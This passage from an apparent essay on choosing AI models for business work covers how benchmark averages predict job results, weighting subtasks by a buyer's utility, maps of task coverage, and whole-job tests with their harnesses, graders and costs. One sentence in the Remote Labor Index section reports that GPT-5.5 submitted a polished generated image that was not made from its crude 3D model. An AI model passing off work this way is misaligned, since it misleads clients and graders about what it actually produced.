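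The plain average explained 77% of the variance in the held-out scores (a correlation of about 0.88), while release timing and scale explained only 46%. Replacing the average with three separate factors raised the share from 77% to 81%, a small but statistically significant improvement. When Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, however, the average predicted better than the three factors. A buyer could use the average for a first estimate of how a model will do on these four tests with little loss of accuracy.

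The result somewhat overstates how well the average predicts work-like tests. When Terminal-Bench v2.1 was the target, the other 11 benchmarks included Terminal-Bench Hard, a closely related test. The average used to predict each of the four work-like tests also included the other three. Zhu notes that leaving out all four at once would be a stricter check, and that the results don't show whether the scores predict professional work outside the leaderboard.

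In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper way to measure the same thing. They generated 50 work requests for each of 43 occupations in GDPval. GPT-5-mini wrote the requests in the role of a worker with a particular job and employer, and GPT-5.2 checked that they were realistic and answerable. Ten models answered the requests, and a judge model compared each answer with one from o3-mini. Within an occupation, the Spearman correlation between the models' rankings on these tests and on GDPval averaged 0.67.

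Wan and colleagues estimate that the requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's, though they have low to medium confidence in the second figure. In most cases, the generated tests predicted GDPval scores at least as well as existing general benchmarks did, although only seven of nine results were statistically significant. This is modest evidence for matching the test to the job.

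With only ten models, the correlation of 0.67 for a typical occupation is barely significant. The 43 occupations don't confirm it independently, because the same ten models appear in all of them. But GDPval has only 30 tasks per occupation, which makes its rankings noisy and lowers the measured correlation. If the rankings on both tests had an assumed reliability of 0.8, the underlying correlation would be 0.67 / 0.8, or about 0.84, by the formula used earlier for trading returns.

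Tests with different job titles may also measure much the same thing. Wan and colleagues ran another 40 generated tests, each about one work activity, such as maintaining medical records. Half covered activities common in public chat logs, and the rest covered less common ones. The model rankings from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.86. A strong common factor would produce this agreement, but so would a judge that gives higher scores to one model's style whatever the subject. A useful check would be whether the test for accountants predicts models' GDPval scores on accountants' tasks better than the test for nurses does.

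The activities differed more in how widely the models' scores spread. The spread was widest on tests of instructing or advising people and narrowest on tests of verifying information or keeping records. The choice between these models may therefore matter little for record-keeping, whichever ranking a buyer uses. But in all of these tests, a chatbot writes an answer without the files and tools that an office agent would use.

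### Where commonsense scores stop helping

Other evidence is much less favourable. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) examined whether scores on commonsense tests predict results on other tasks that should need common sense. They tested 23 openly available models from six families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The predictors were four popular benchmarks (WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA) and a revised version of each. The eight target tasks included recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and identifying a character's false beliefs.

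Across the eight tasks, the average rank correlation with a commonsense benchmark ranged from 0.25 to 0.38. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by about six places on average. With random orderings of 23 models, the average difference would be about 7.7 places, so the benchmark rankings were only about a quarter closer to the task rankings than chance.

The top of the ranking was unreliable too. Gevers and Daelemans compared the top three models on a benchmark with the top three on a task, dividing the number of models on both lists by the number on at least one. One shared model gives 0.20, and two give 0.50. The best benchmark, WinoGrande, averaged 0.25, compared with about 0.08 by chance. It therefore helps, but its top three usually include only about one of the three best models for the task.

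They also checked whether commonsense scores add information beyond model size and general performance. One method adjusted both sets of ranks for model size, model family and scores on three tests of other skills. None of the remaining correlations was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. However, with 23 models and that many adjustments, a correlation would need to exceed roughly 0.5 to be significant even before that correction.

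The other method, which is closer to a buyer's problem, fits a prediction rule on five model families and applies it to the sixth. The rule first used only model size and the average of the three other tests, then added the average of the commonsense tests. Its accuracy is given as R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and anything below 0 is worse than guessing the mean. Adding the commonsense average raised R² from −0.28 to 0.48 for the false-belief task, and from 0.04 to 0.45 for TRIP, which requires following physical changes through a story. For sarcasm and for CEI, a set of 31 questions about emotions and attitudes in social situations, every version of the rule had a negative R².

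An average of four narrow tests therefore helped a lot in predicting performance on two of the eight tasks, did not help on two others, and gave smaller or inconsistent gains on the rest. Commonsense benchmarks from the same domain as a task, such as social reasoning, did not reliably predict performance on it better than the other benchmarks did.

Repairing a benchmark didn't help either. Most revised versions ranked the models much as the originals did. The exception was WinoWhat, a paraphrased WinoGrande, which had a correlation of only 0.35 with the false-belief task, compared with 0.88 for the original. Removing faulty or easily guessed questions may still make scores fairer, but it doesn't necessarily make them better predictors.

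Some of the weak results probably come from the target tasks. CEI has 31 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about nine points, and even an excellent predictor would have trouble with it. The newest models date from 2024, and the study scored them by the probability they gave each answer option, not by the text they wrote. The eight tasks are also subtasks, so the study doesn't test whether a commonsense average predicts finished work. Its uneven predictions on these tasks are a reason to check before assuming that it does.

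### Close rivals

One study found a correlation of 0.88 and another found about 0.3, partly because the researchers averaged different tests. Any such correlation also depends on how much the models differ from one another, as shown by the formula that helped explain the weak link between MMLU and SWE-bench Verified.

Suppose that, across all models, average scores account for a share r² of the variance in job success and other causes account for the remaining 1 − r². In a narrower group, such as the leading models, the averages might have only u times the full standard deviation. The first part then shrinks to r²u², while the second stays the same. The correlation falls from r to ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²), so a correlation of 0.8 drops to about 0.37 when u = 0.3. This happens because the leading models differ less in what the average measures, so other causes explain a larger share of the differences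 in their job success. The average is still as good a measure as before, and the job depends on ability just as much.

On the finance tests in FINESSE-Bench, the top ten models' public scores covered about a quarter of the full range. If the standard deviation shrank in the same proportion, the narrower spread alone would explain most of the fall in correlation from 0.80 to 0.18, and chance could explain the rest.

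The same arithmetic limits the rank-one result. After equal practice, the first component accounted for 86% of the variance and the rest for 14%. Among models whose spread on the first component is 0.3 times the full spread, that component's variance shrinks from 86 to 7.7 (86 × 0.3²), while the remaining variance stays at 14. The first component then accounts for only 36% of the variance among these models.

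When models differ less in general ability, their benchmark scores tend to correlate less, which can also look like a change in the nature of the models. Krakauer found that the average correlation among four benchmarks was 0.90 for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 0.43 for those released from September 2024 onwards. The first principal component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64%. Krakauer links these changes to the arrival of models specialised in reasoning. But the correlation would have fallen by the same amount without any new specialisation if the spread in general ability had shrunk to 0.29 of its earlier size.

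Some evidence suggests that the spread did shrink. On Krakauer's scale of general ability, models from the earlier period range from 0 (Llama 2 70B) to at least 58 (GPT-4), while two models from the later period, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, both score 100. But the later period contains only four models, too few to tell which explanation is right.

Comparing only models of the same age lowers the correlation less than comparing only a few leaders. If release date accounts for half of the variation in the average, as it does for Zhu's dominant factor, then models released together have about 0.7 of the full spread. That would lower the correlation from 0.88 to about 0.79. Comparing only a few leaders, with 0.3 of the full spread (u = 0.3), would lower it to 0.48.

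### Ruling models out and picking a winner

The chance that the model with the higher average also does the job better can be calculated from the correlation between average scores and job results and the gap between the two models' averages. The table gives this gap in standard deviations across all the models. If the averages on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of five points, a half-point lead is a gap of 0.1. The calculation assumes that average scores and job results both follow a bell curve.

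| Gap in average scores | Correlation 0.67 | Correlation 0.80 | Correlation 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 54% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| 1 | 74% | 83% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 97% | 99.5% |

A gap of two standard deviations is usually enough to rule out the weaker model, even at the lowest of these correlations. A bank with 30 candidates could use a broad average to discard the bottom half and spend its time on the rest. An average can also help in choosing between a small and a large model from the same developer, or between this year's model and one from two years ago, because those gaps tend to be wide. The lower-scoring model could still be the better choice if the bank has a special requirement that the other doesn't meet, such as being able to use the bank's software.

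If the gap between first and third place is 0.1, however, the first-ranked model is the better one for the job only 53–55% of the time, and raising the correlation from 0.67 to 0.88 hardly changes that. Running more questions from the same tests wouldn't help much either, since it would only make the averages more precise.

With no other information, the third-ranked model is almost as good a choice as the first, so the bank could reasonably choose the third if its price is lower. But the two may still perform very differently on the job. At a correlation of 0.8 between averages and job results, the job results of models with identical averages have a standard deviation 0.6 times that of all models. The best of three such models would, on average, beat one picked at random by about half the standard deviation across all models. The bank could gain roughly that much by having all three value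 the same few dozen companies before it buys, minus what it loses because such a small trial is noisy.

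## Which work the subtasks cover, and how to weight them for a given use

Models with nearly equal averages can differ substantially on a particular job, partly because the job needs skills none of the tests cover. An average also overweights skills that are easy to test, because many subtasks test them.

Suppose that the tests cover a share c of a job's value, and that Model A leads Model B by d points on that share. B is still the better choice for the whole job if it leads on the untested share by more than

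d × c / (1 − c)

points. If the tests cover 60% of the job and A leads by 4 points, B needs a lead of more than 6 points on the rest. If they cover only 10%, a lead of half a point is enough.

This arithmetic overstates the chance of a reversal, because a model that is much better at the tested work is usually better at the untested work too. Poor coverage, like other faults in an average, matters most when models have similar scores.

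### How test makers choose their items

The surest way to get test items that resemble a job's tasks is to define the full set of tasks and sample from it at random. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 7.0% used only random sampling. Another 12.3% took all their items from datasets that were easy to get. More than half (55.2%) chose at least some items deliberately to represent a defined set of tasks, which is better than choosing them for convenience but leaves the proportions to the test maker's judgment.

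42.6% of the benchmarks contain items from earlier ones, along with the choices made in writing those items. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers, which are common in a company's accounts.

How easily a task can be scored also affects whether it gets tested. Exact matching with a stored answer was at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of the benchmarks and all of it in 40.7%. This method works for a question about a ratio but not for a memo that recommends a price. Hong and colleagues also point out that benchmarks often stick to tasks that are easy to grade.

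The review makes eight recommendations to test makers: define the ability being measured, keep other skills from affecting the score, sample items that represent the task, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyze the errors, and justify the test's relevance to real use. The checklist for the first includes listing what has been left out and measuring the parts of a composite ability separately. That would help buyers, since 61.2% of the benchmarks test an ability defined as a composite.

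However, all eight recommendations are about single benchmarks. A leaderboard could combine ten tests that each follow all eight and still include nothing on legal drafting. The review is also limited to conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many tests from companies, including most of those in the indices that buyers now consult.

### Two maps of the work that benchmarks test

To see what a collection of benchmarks leaves out, researchers need a list of the work people do. They usually use O*NET, a US government database that lists occupations and the tasks in each. Two projects in 2026 used language models to match benchmark items to it.

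*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. GPT-5 matched a sample of 10,288 tasks to kinds of work and to general skills, such as getting information or coordinating with others. Two people checked 90 of the matches, and agreement was about 90%.

Together, the benchmarks covered 13 of 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of 41 skills (85.4%). These figures overstate their coverage, because a skill counts as covered if even one item matches it. Most items are about computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. The benchmarks focus mostly on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which represent less than 5% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. They largely omit skills in dealing with other people.

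A test with more tasks doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of work. WebShop's 12,251 online shopping tasks cover 8.7% of the job families, while GDPval's 220 tasks cover 47.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, since the favored fields have instructions that are easy to write and results that are easy to check.

Item counts overstate the effect on rankings, however, because an index usually averages benchmark scores, so a test with 12,000 items has no more influence than one with 200. Eight of the 43 benchmarks test software engineering, which would give the field 19% of the weight in a plain average. That is still well above its share of employment, but much less than its share of the items.

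The other project is Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks in which models carry out tasks instead of answering questions. It left out benchmarks that the best models had nearly mastered and limited how many came from each job family. A task counts as covered if a language model matched at least five benchmark prompts to it. The 29 benchmarks cover 924 of O*NET's 18,797 tasks, and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

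The two maps can give quite different impressions of the same field:

| Job family | Share of work that is digital (Wang and colleagues) | Share of benchmark items (Wang and colleagues) | Occupations with a covered task (Mercor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 21 of 56 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 19 of 56 |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 5 of 7 |

Legal work looks almost untested on one map and fairly well tested on the other. The projects used different benchmarks, and Mercor's limit on each job family favors variety. Mercor's measure is also generous, because it counts an occupation as covered if just one of its tasks is. The 208 covered occupations have about 4.4 covered tasks each, while the average O*NET occupation has about 20 tasks. Within legal work, the benchmarks cover many of the tasks that AI could affect for lawyers, but hardly any for legal secretaries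 or court clerks.

Five prompts are also far too few to rank models. On five pass-or-fail items, a score near 50% has a standard error of 22 points. For a 10-point gap between two models to equal two standard errors, that task alone would need about 200 items.

### How far to trust the maps

Mercor has a commercial interest in the finding that most work is untested, because it sells evaluations and training data to AI developers and other firms. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced in November that the company had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation to expand that business. Mercor's own APEX benchmarks are among the 29, and they are the only ones on which it checked the automated matching against human experts.

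Mercor acknowledges the main weaknesses. Its incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look lower than it is, and leaving out nearly mastered tests has a similar effect on tasks that models find easy. The 90% figure also depends on another language model's estimates of how long people spend on each task. It covers all working hours, including those of roofers and waiters, so the gap in office work is probably smaller. But Wang and colleagues, using a different selection of benchmarks, also concluded that tests concentrate on a small part of the economy.

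Adding tasks to a benchmark can change the order of models with similar scores. In *APEX Benchmarks*, Mercor added its own tasks to an existing public benchmark. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra lead three versions of Muse Spark by 0.5 to 1.4 points on the original benchmark, but trail all three by up to 2 points on the extended one. Gaps this small could be due to chance, and the new tasks may be harder as well as different, so this is only weak evidence that better coverage would correct a ranking.

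Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, note that O*NET's surveys are slow to update. The samples can also be small. The example entry in O*NET's *Task Statements*, on conducting surveys, is based on 26 respondents.

In *TaskNet*, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) interviewed 132 workers to build alternative task lists for six occupations. Of the 202 resulting task statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET (Nordqvist, 2026, *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*). When other workers described their jobs, the new lists covered 89% of the tasks they reported and O*NET covered 79%. A map based on O*NET can't show whether benchmarks neglect the roughly one-fifth of reported tasks that O*NET misses. The interviews also missed some tasks, matching only 75% of those O*NET lists (EconoTimes, 2026, *Worker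 Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database*).

A benchmark can also match an occupation without resembling the job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests of paid work and found their tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but a manager's assignments are often vague and tied to other work.

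### From scores to usefulness

National employment figures are little help to a buyer choosing weights, because each buyer needs to know how useful a model would be for its own mix of work. A test suite full of programming suits a software company, but most of it would be irrelevant to a law firm.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, used microeconomics to treat both the leaderboard and the person using a model as consumers who get some benefit, or utility, from it. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy gets the same utility from a slow, expensive model as from an efficient one with the same score, but the user gets less from the slow, expensive one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed that leaderboards report practical figures such as model size, energy efficiency and response time.

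A simple version of a buyer's utility, in money per month, is

U_m = Σ_k n_k × v_k × p_mk − c_m

Here n_k is the number of tasks of kind k, v_k is how much more a success is worth than a failure, p_mk is the share of those tasks that model m does properly, and c_m is the cost of using the model. The weight on each kind of task is n_k × v_k, so a rare task can matter a lot if mistakes on it are serious.

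Take two invented models that have done the same three kinds of work:

| | Extracting figures | Drafting memos | Writing spreadsheet code | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 85% | 80% |
| Model B | 88% | 80% | 66% | 78% |

Each month, a data firm extracts 8,000 figures, drafts 100 memos and does 400 small coding jobs. An advisory firm extracts 500 figures, drafts 300 memos and does 50 coding jobs. For both firms, each success is worth $1 on a figure, $50 on a memo and $20 on a coding job.

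| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Data firm: value of successes | $17,400 | $16,320 |
| Data firm: cost of the model | $1,500 | $900 |
| **Data firm: utility** | **$15,900** | **$15,420** |
| Advisory firm: value of successes | $10,325 | $13,100 |
| Advisory firm: cost of the model | $300 | $200 |
| **Advisory firm: utility** | **$10,025** | **$12,900** |

The data firm should buy A and the advisory firm should buy B, although both are looking at the same scores. The leaderboard's order is therefore wrong for one of them. If A became over $480 a month more expensive for the data firm, B would be the better buy there too.

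The scores in this example are success rates on the kinds of task the firms do. Scores on subtasks such as FinQA are a less accurate guide to performance on those tasks, because some skills show up only when a model has to combine the steps of a job.

### If the weights are guesses

One objection to weighting subtasks is that nobody knows the right weights. Firms rarely record how many memos they draft, let alone what a good one is worth. A manager who prefers a certain model could also pick weights that favor it, whereas a plain average at least comes out the same for everyone.

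But equal weights are also a guess, made without looking at the buyer's work. A buyer can usually do better with modest effort, by drawing 200 past tasks at random and sorting them by kind. If a kind makes up 20% of the work, the estimate of its share will have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Setting the weights before anyone sees the scores removes most of the room for favoritism.

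Public records of AI use are a poorer source. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed US workers and found that measures based on chat logs tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities shared by many occupations. They also found that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI, so people with the same job title may need quite different things from a model.

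How much the weights matter depends on which models the buyer is comparing. Suppose an index averages ten tests with loadings of 0.8 on general ability, as in the earlier example, and a buyer gives one of them half of the total weight. Across all models, the new average correlates with the old one at 0.96, so the change makes little difference. Among leading models, whose spread in ability is 0.3 times that of all models, the correlation is 0.77, and the choice of weights can easily decide which model ranks first.

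A buyer can check how much a choice depends on the expected workload by finding the workload at which it would change. In the example, each additional memo shifts the comparison by $10 in B's favour, because B is 20 points better at memos worth $50. The data firm currently drafts 100 memos a month, and B would become its better choice above 148. The advisory firm would have to drop from 300 memos to fewer than 13 before A became the better choice.

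Several guesses can be wrong at once, so a tougher check is to move them all against the preferred model. Suppose each n_k × v_k could be 50% too high or too low. In the worst case, the data firm's choice, A, would lose to B by $1,060, but the advisory firm's choice, B, would still beat A by about $1,260.

The worst case is unlikely. If the errors in the three weights are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations of 30%, A is the better choice for the data firm about 80% of the time, and B is the better choice for the advisory firm more than 99% of the time.

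Uncertain scores can matter as much as uncertain weights. If each model's memo score comes from only 50 memos, the 20-point gap has a standard error of about 9 points. Including that error lowers the two probabilities to about 75% and 96%. The data firm would learn more from testing another 100 memos than from debating whether a memo is worth $50 or $60.

A choice that fails these checks may still cost the buyer little. If the data firm bought A and then found it was drafting 200 memos a month, the firm would be $520 a month worse off than with B, out of a total of more than $18,000. When the winner changes under different plausible weights but the margins are small, it makes sense to treat the models as tied and choose on other grounds, such as reliability or how easily the firm could switch later.

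### One model for each role

A buyer can use different models for different tasks. The data firm could use A for figures and code and B for memos, which would add $1,000 a month to the value of its successes. That is worth doing if the second model adds less than that in fees, testing and maintenance. The advisory firm would gain only $225 from a similar split, so it should probably stick with B.

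In *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work*, Ozaki (2026) tested 20 downloadable models on a desktop workstation, because scientific journals often can't send unpublished manuscripts to an outside AI service. The eight tasks included finding breaches of a journal's rules, suggesting points for a peer review, checking figures, and looking up references with online tools.

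No model led on everything. The largest, an 81-gigabyte version of Qwen3.5, found 36 of 40 planted rule breaches but came fifth of 17 on peer review. The 17-gigabyte Qwen3.8 found 33 breaches and came first on peer review. Neither model got any of four journal abbreviations right when it had to look them up. The 9.6-gigabyte Gemma 4 got all four right, though it came tenth on rule breaches.

Ozaki assigned the 81-gigabyte model to rules, one 17-gigabyte model to peer review, the other to figures, and Gemma 4 to references. Together the four models would need 136 gibibytes of memory, more than the machine's 119, though it could load them one at a time. Three models might be enough, because both 17-gigabyte models found every planted defect in the figures, so the one that did best on peer review could apparently do both jobs.

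Some of the role winners may also have won by luck. The difference between 36 and 33 breaches is only about one standard error. The peer review test used 12 points from reviews of a single paper, and the winner found six. If 17 equally good models each had a one-in-three chance of finding each point, the best would typically find seven. Choosing the top scorer for every role on tests this small will make a team of models look better than it is. Changing the prompt also changed the number of breaches found, by as many as 11 among models that gave usable answers under both main prompts.

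Pooling subtasks into one score weights each by its number of questions, which can go unnoticed. One editorial task included 8 references to convert into the journal's style and 10 questions to answer in Japanese. Nemotron converted no references and answered 8 questions, while gpt-oss-20b converted 4 references and answered no questions. A pooled score puts Nemotron ahead by 8 to 4, but an office that only needs its references converted should choose gpt-oss-20b. Ozaki reported the two scores separately for this reason.

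The right weights also depend on what else could do the work. Ozaki wrote a short program, without a language model, that found 31 of the 40 rule breaches in under a tenth of a second, including all 4 that the best model had missed. If a journal runs such a program first, that model adds 9 breaches instead of 36, so the journal should compare models on those 9.

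## Tests built on whole pieces of work

Even carefully weighted subtask scores come from separate tests, while a single job may need all the tested skills at once. The direct remedy is to give models whole jobs and judge the finished work. Several tests now do this, but they differ in their tasks, tools, graders and scoring rules, and those differences can change which model ranks first.

### Where the tasks come from

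Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from work that freelancers had already done. They bought past projects, mostly through the platform Upwork, and kept 240, each with a brief, the input files and the professional's finished product. On average, a project took the professional 28.9 hours and cost $633. Many projects are visual, such as product animations and floor plans, because graders had to be able to inspect every result in a web browser. The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team.

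GDPval covers more ordinary office work. Experts devised its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment, and a task takes a professional about seven hours. Brand and Burnham consider the freelance projects more realistic than these tasks because the projects were real jobs.

To build *Agents' Last Exam*, a test led from Berkeley, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 experts for projects they had completed. The test has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from manufacturing to law. It includes a task only if the result can be checked against something definite. "Design an RPG game with monsters" fails this requirement, but reproducing an existing game passes, because a program can compare the maps and characters. The requirement makes grading consistent, but it favors jobs with a known right answer. A valuation, for example, would be easier to include if the instructions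 fixed the growth rate, but then the test would not measure how well models choose one.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) based the mix of tasks in *Claw-Eval-Live* on demand. They used the 500 most popular add-on skills in ClawHub, a public directory for AI agents, to decide how many tasks of each kind to write. They kept 105 of the 157 workable candidates. For each candidate, they counted the pairs of pilot models whose scores agreed with a designated order. An optimisation program then chose the set with the highest total count that still covered every kind of task.

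That last step is a problem for anyone comparing models. Suppose there were only two pilot models, and the one designated as stronger did better on 80 candidates and the other on 77. The rule would keep all 80 of the first model's wins but only 25 of the second's. The effect is weaker with more models and the coverage requirement, but the rule still partly determines how the pilot models rank on this test.

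### Files, tools and instructions

A model's score on a long job depends heavily on its harness. In *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-5.4 passed 7.2% of the tasks in one harness (Codex) and 20.5% in another (OpenClaw). Sun and colleagues estimate that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice among well-made harnesses. Even so, changing the harness could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

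In *EVOCOWORK*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran two models on the same 240 office tasks. In the harness Claude Code, GLM 5.3 scored 42.3 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 33.9. In OpenCode, GLM 5.3 averaged about 25.0 and Sonnet 5 scored 32.5. GLM's scores fell most on spreadsheets and on jobs that need several matching files. A firm that uses OpenCode would choose the lower-scoring model for its setup if it relied on the Claude Code results.

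The choice of tools can have a similar effect. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, ran Kimi K2.6 with three sets of tools on their own 100 office tasks and on the office tasks in OSWorld, a test of using desktop software:

| What the agent could do | OmegaUse-OfficeVal | OSWorld office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Write code only | 14.4 | 55.6 |
| Use the screen and mouse only | 0.8 | 68.9 |
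| Both | 13.8 | 77.6 |

Working by mouse is more successful than working by code on one test, but it fails almost completely on OmegaUse-OfficeVal. The tasks in OmegaUse-OfficeVal are longer, so small clicking errors have more chances to accumulate.

### Who judges the result

In GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which, and say which is better or call it a tie. The result is easy to understand but depends on what the grader values. In the first results, Claude did especially well on appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and calculation. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how the graders were led to judge as paying customers would.

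For the Remote Labor Index, three people compare each product with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics first, but found that a design could meet the listed requirements and still look unprofessional. They report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time. Because the graders rejected nearly everything, they would have agreed often even by chance. Two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree 95% of the time.

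Human grading is also slow. Each judgment takes 11.4 minutes on average, so making three judgments on each of 240 projects takes about 137 hours per model. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* acknowledges that this makes it hard to test new agents often.

The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to see whether it could replace human judges. The judge, a model, opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. After being adjusted to match human verdicts on four earlier models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. Such a judge can miss flaws like the one in GPT-5.5's bathroom redesign. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator along with a crude 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D model would know that the picture wasn't made from it.

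The judge's ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, so its errors were mostly in the level of the scores. Such errors matter little to someone who only wants to know which model is better. However, the correlation depends largely on the judge placing the two new models above the old ones. It scored the two new models less than a point apart, so it would be little help in choosing between them.

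*Agents' Last Exam* and *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* rely mainly on programs that inspect the finished files. Zhou and colleagues avoid model judges partly because replacing an outdated judge would make old and new scores impossible to compare. Programs score the same file the same way every time, but they can be consistently too strict. On *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, the best human submission for each task averaged only 27.8 out of 100, and 29% of these submissions scored zero. Either the junior workers who made them did poor work or the checks reject files that an office would use. Comparing the scores with managers' decisions to accept or reject the same files would help determine which.

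### Partial credit or a pass mark

A grader who has checked a list of requirements can report the average share of points earned or count the jobs that reach a pass mark. These two invented models did the same four jobs:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 | Average | Passed at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 of 4 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 3 of 4 |

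A has the higher average, but B has the higher pass rate. If the pass mark were lowered to 0.75, A would pass four jobs and B three. If it were raised to 1, neither would pass any.

Claw-Eval-Live reports both kinds of score for 13 models. Its tasks include 87 workflows in simulated business services, such as email and customer records, and 18 repairs to files or software. Each task gets a score from 0 to 1, and the pass mark is 0.80.

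| Model | Tasks passed | Rank | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.7% | 1 | 83.6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.8% | 2 | 81.7 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 9 | 69.3 | 13 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 49.5% | 12 | 72.7 | 9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 43.8% | 13 | 70.4 | 12 |

DeepSeek passes eight more tasks than Doubao but has a lower average score, so it must score lower on the tasks it fails. Across all 13 models, the two rankings correlate at about 0.92, and the top models have the same positions in both. If the results are independent, a lead of eight tasks out of 105 is only about 1.1 standard errors, which doesn't establish that DeepSeek is better at finishing work. But both scores come from the same runs, so luck in the runs can't explain why they rank the models differently.

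As with the three-part workflows in EntCollabBench, the right score depends on whether an employee can finish the model's work or has to start again. The average suits work that an employee can finish, provided the points reflect repair time, and the pass rate suits work that has to be redone. Claw-Eval-Live ranks by pass rate and uses the average to break ties.

Some faults make the rest of a job worthless, and an ordinary average can't reflect that. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* deals with this by first checking whether the file opens and is usable:

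score = U × max(0, points earned − points lost) / maximum points

U is 1 if the file passes every usability check and 0 otherwise. On a job worth 20 points, a model that earns 14 but loses 3 for damaging existing content scores 55%. If its file won't open, the model scores zero. Many tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* work similarly. For example, instructions for a cutting machine earn points for accuracy only if they avoid a collision.

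GDP.pdf, one of the stricter tests, measures how well models answer professional questions from long documents. It gives credit only when a response meets every requirement. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported pass rates of 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1. An all-or-nothing rule suits work that nobody will check, but it gives a response with one small omission the same score as a useless one.

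Success rates on single attempts don't measure reliability over repeated attempts. According to *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of this field, one test of professional work reports success on a single attempt, on at least one of eight, and on all eight. Suppose Model A always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the others, while Model B has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at any task. A scores 50% on all three measures. B scores 60% on single attempts and succeeds at least once in eight on nearly every task, but succeeds all eight times on fewer than 2%. B is therefore the better choice for a firm that can recognise a good result and discard the rest, while A is better for one that needs to know in advance which jobs it can delegate.

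### What a finished job costs

Developers usually quote prices per token, but models use very different numbers of tokens for the same job. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 scored the same on its index at their highest settings, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63. Astra used about a third as many output tokens.

Dividing the total cost by the number of passes gives a more useful figure. On Claw-Eval-Live, Opus 4.6 passed 70 tasks for $31.61, or 45 cents per pass, and GPT-5.4 passed 67 for $6.27, or 9 cents per pass. In *Agents' Last Exam*, the listed costs add up to about $570 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and $2,400 for Fable 5 in Claude Code, although GPT-5.5 passed slightly more tasks.

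A failed attempt also has consequences. If a firm has to hire a professional whenever the model fails, the most it should pay for an attempt is

chance of success × cost of the professional

At the Remote Labor Index's average price of $633 per project, the break-even limit on spending per attempt is about $100 for Fable 5, $53 for Opus 4.8 and $40 for GPT-5.5, including the cost of checking the work. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. Fable 5 could therefore complete the most projects and still cost more than it earned if its attempts often used most of the $150. The true limits are probably lower, because models may succeed mainly on cheaper projects. Manus, the index's first leader, completed six projects worth $287 each on average.

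### Where the leading models stand

The latest results come from different months and in some cases include only some of the leading models:

| Test | Grader | Leading models in order |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, Artificial Analysis version, June 2026 | A model compares two products | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | Three people, by majority | Fable 5 (15.8%), Opus 4.8 (8.3%), GPT-5.5 (6.3%) |
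| *Agents' Last Exam*, June 2026 | Mostly programs | GPT-5.5 (24.0%), Fable 5 (22.0%), Opus 4.8 (15.8%) |
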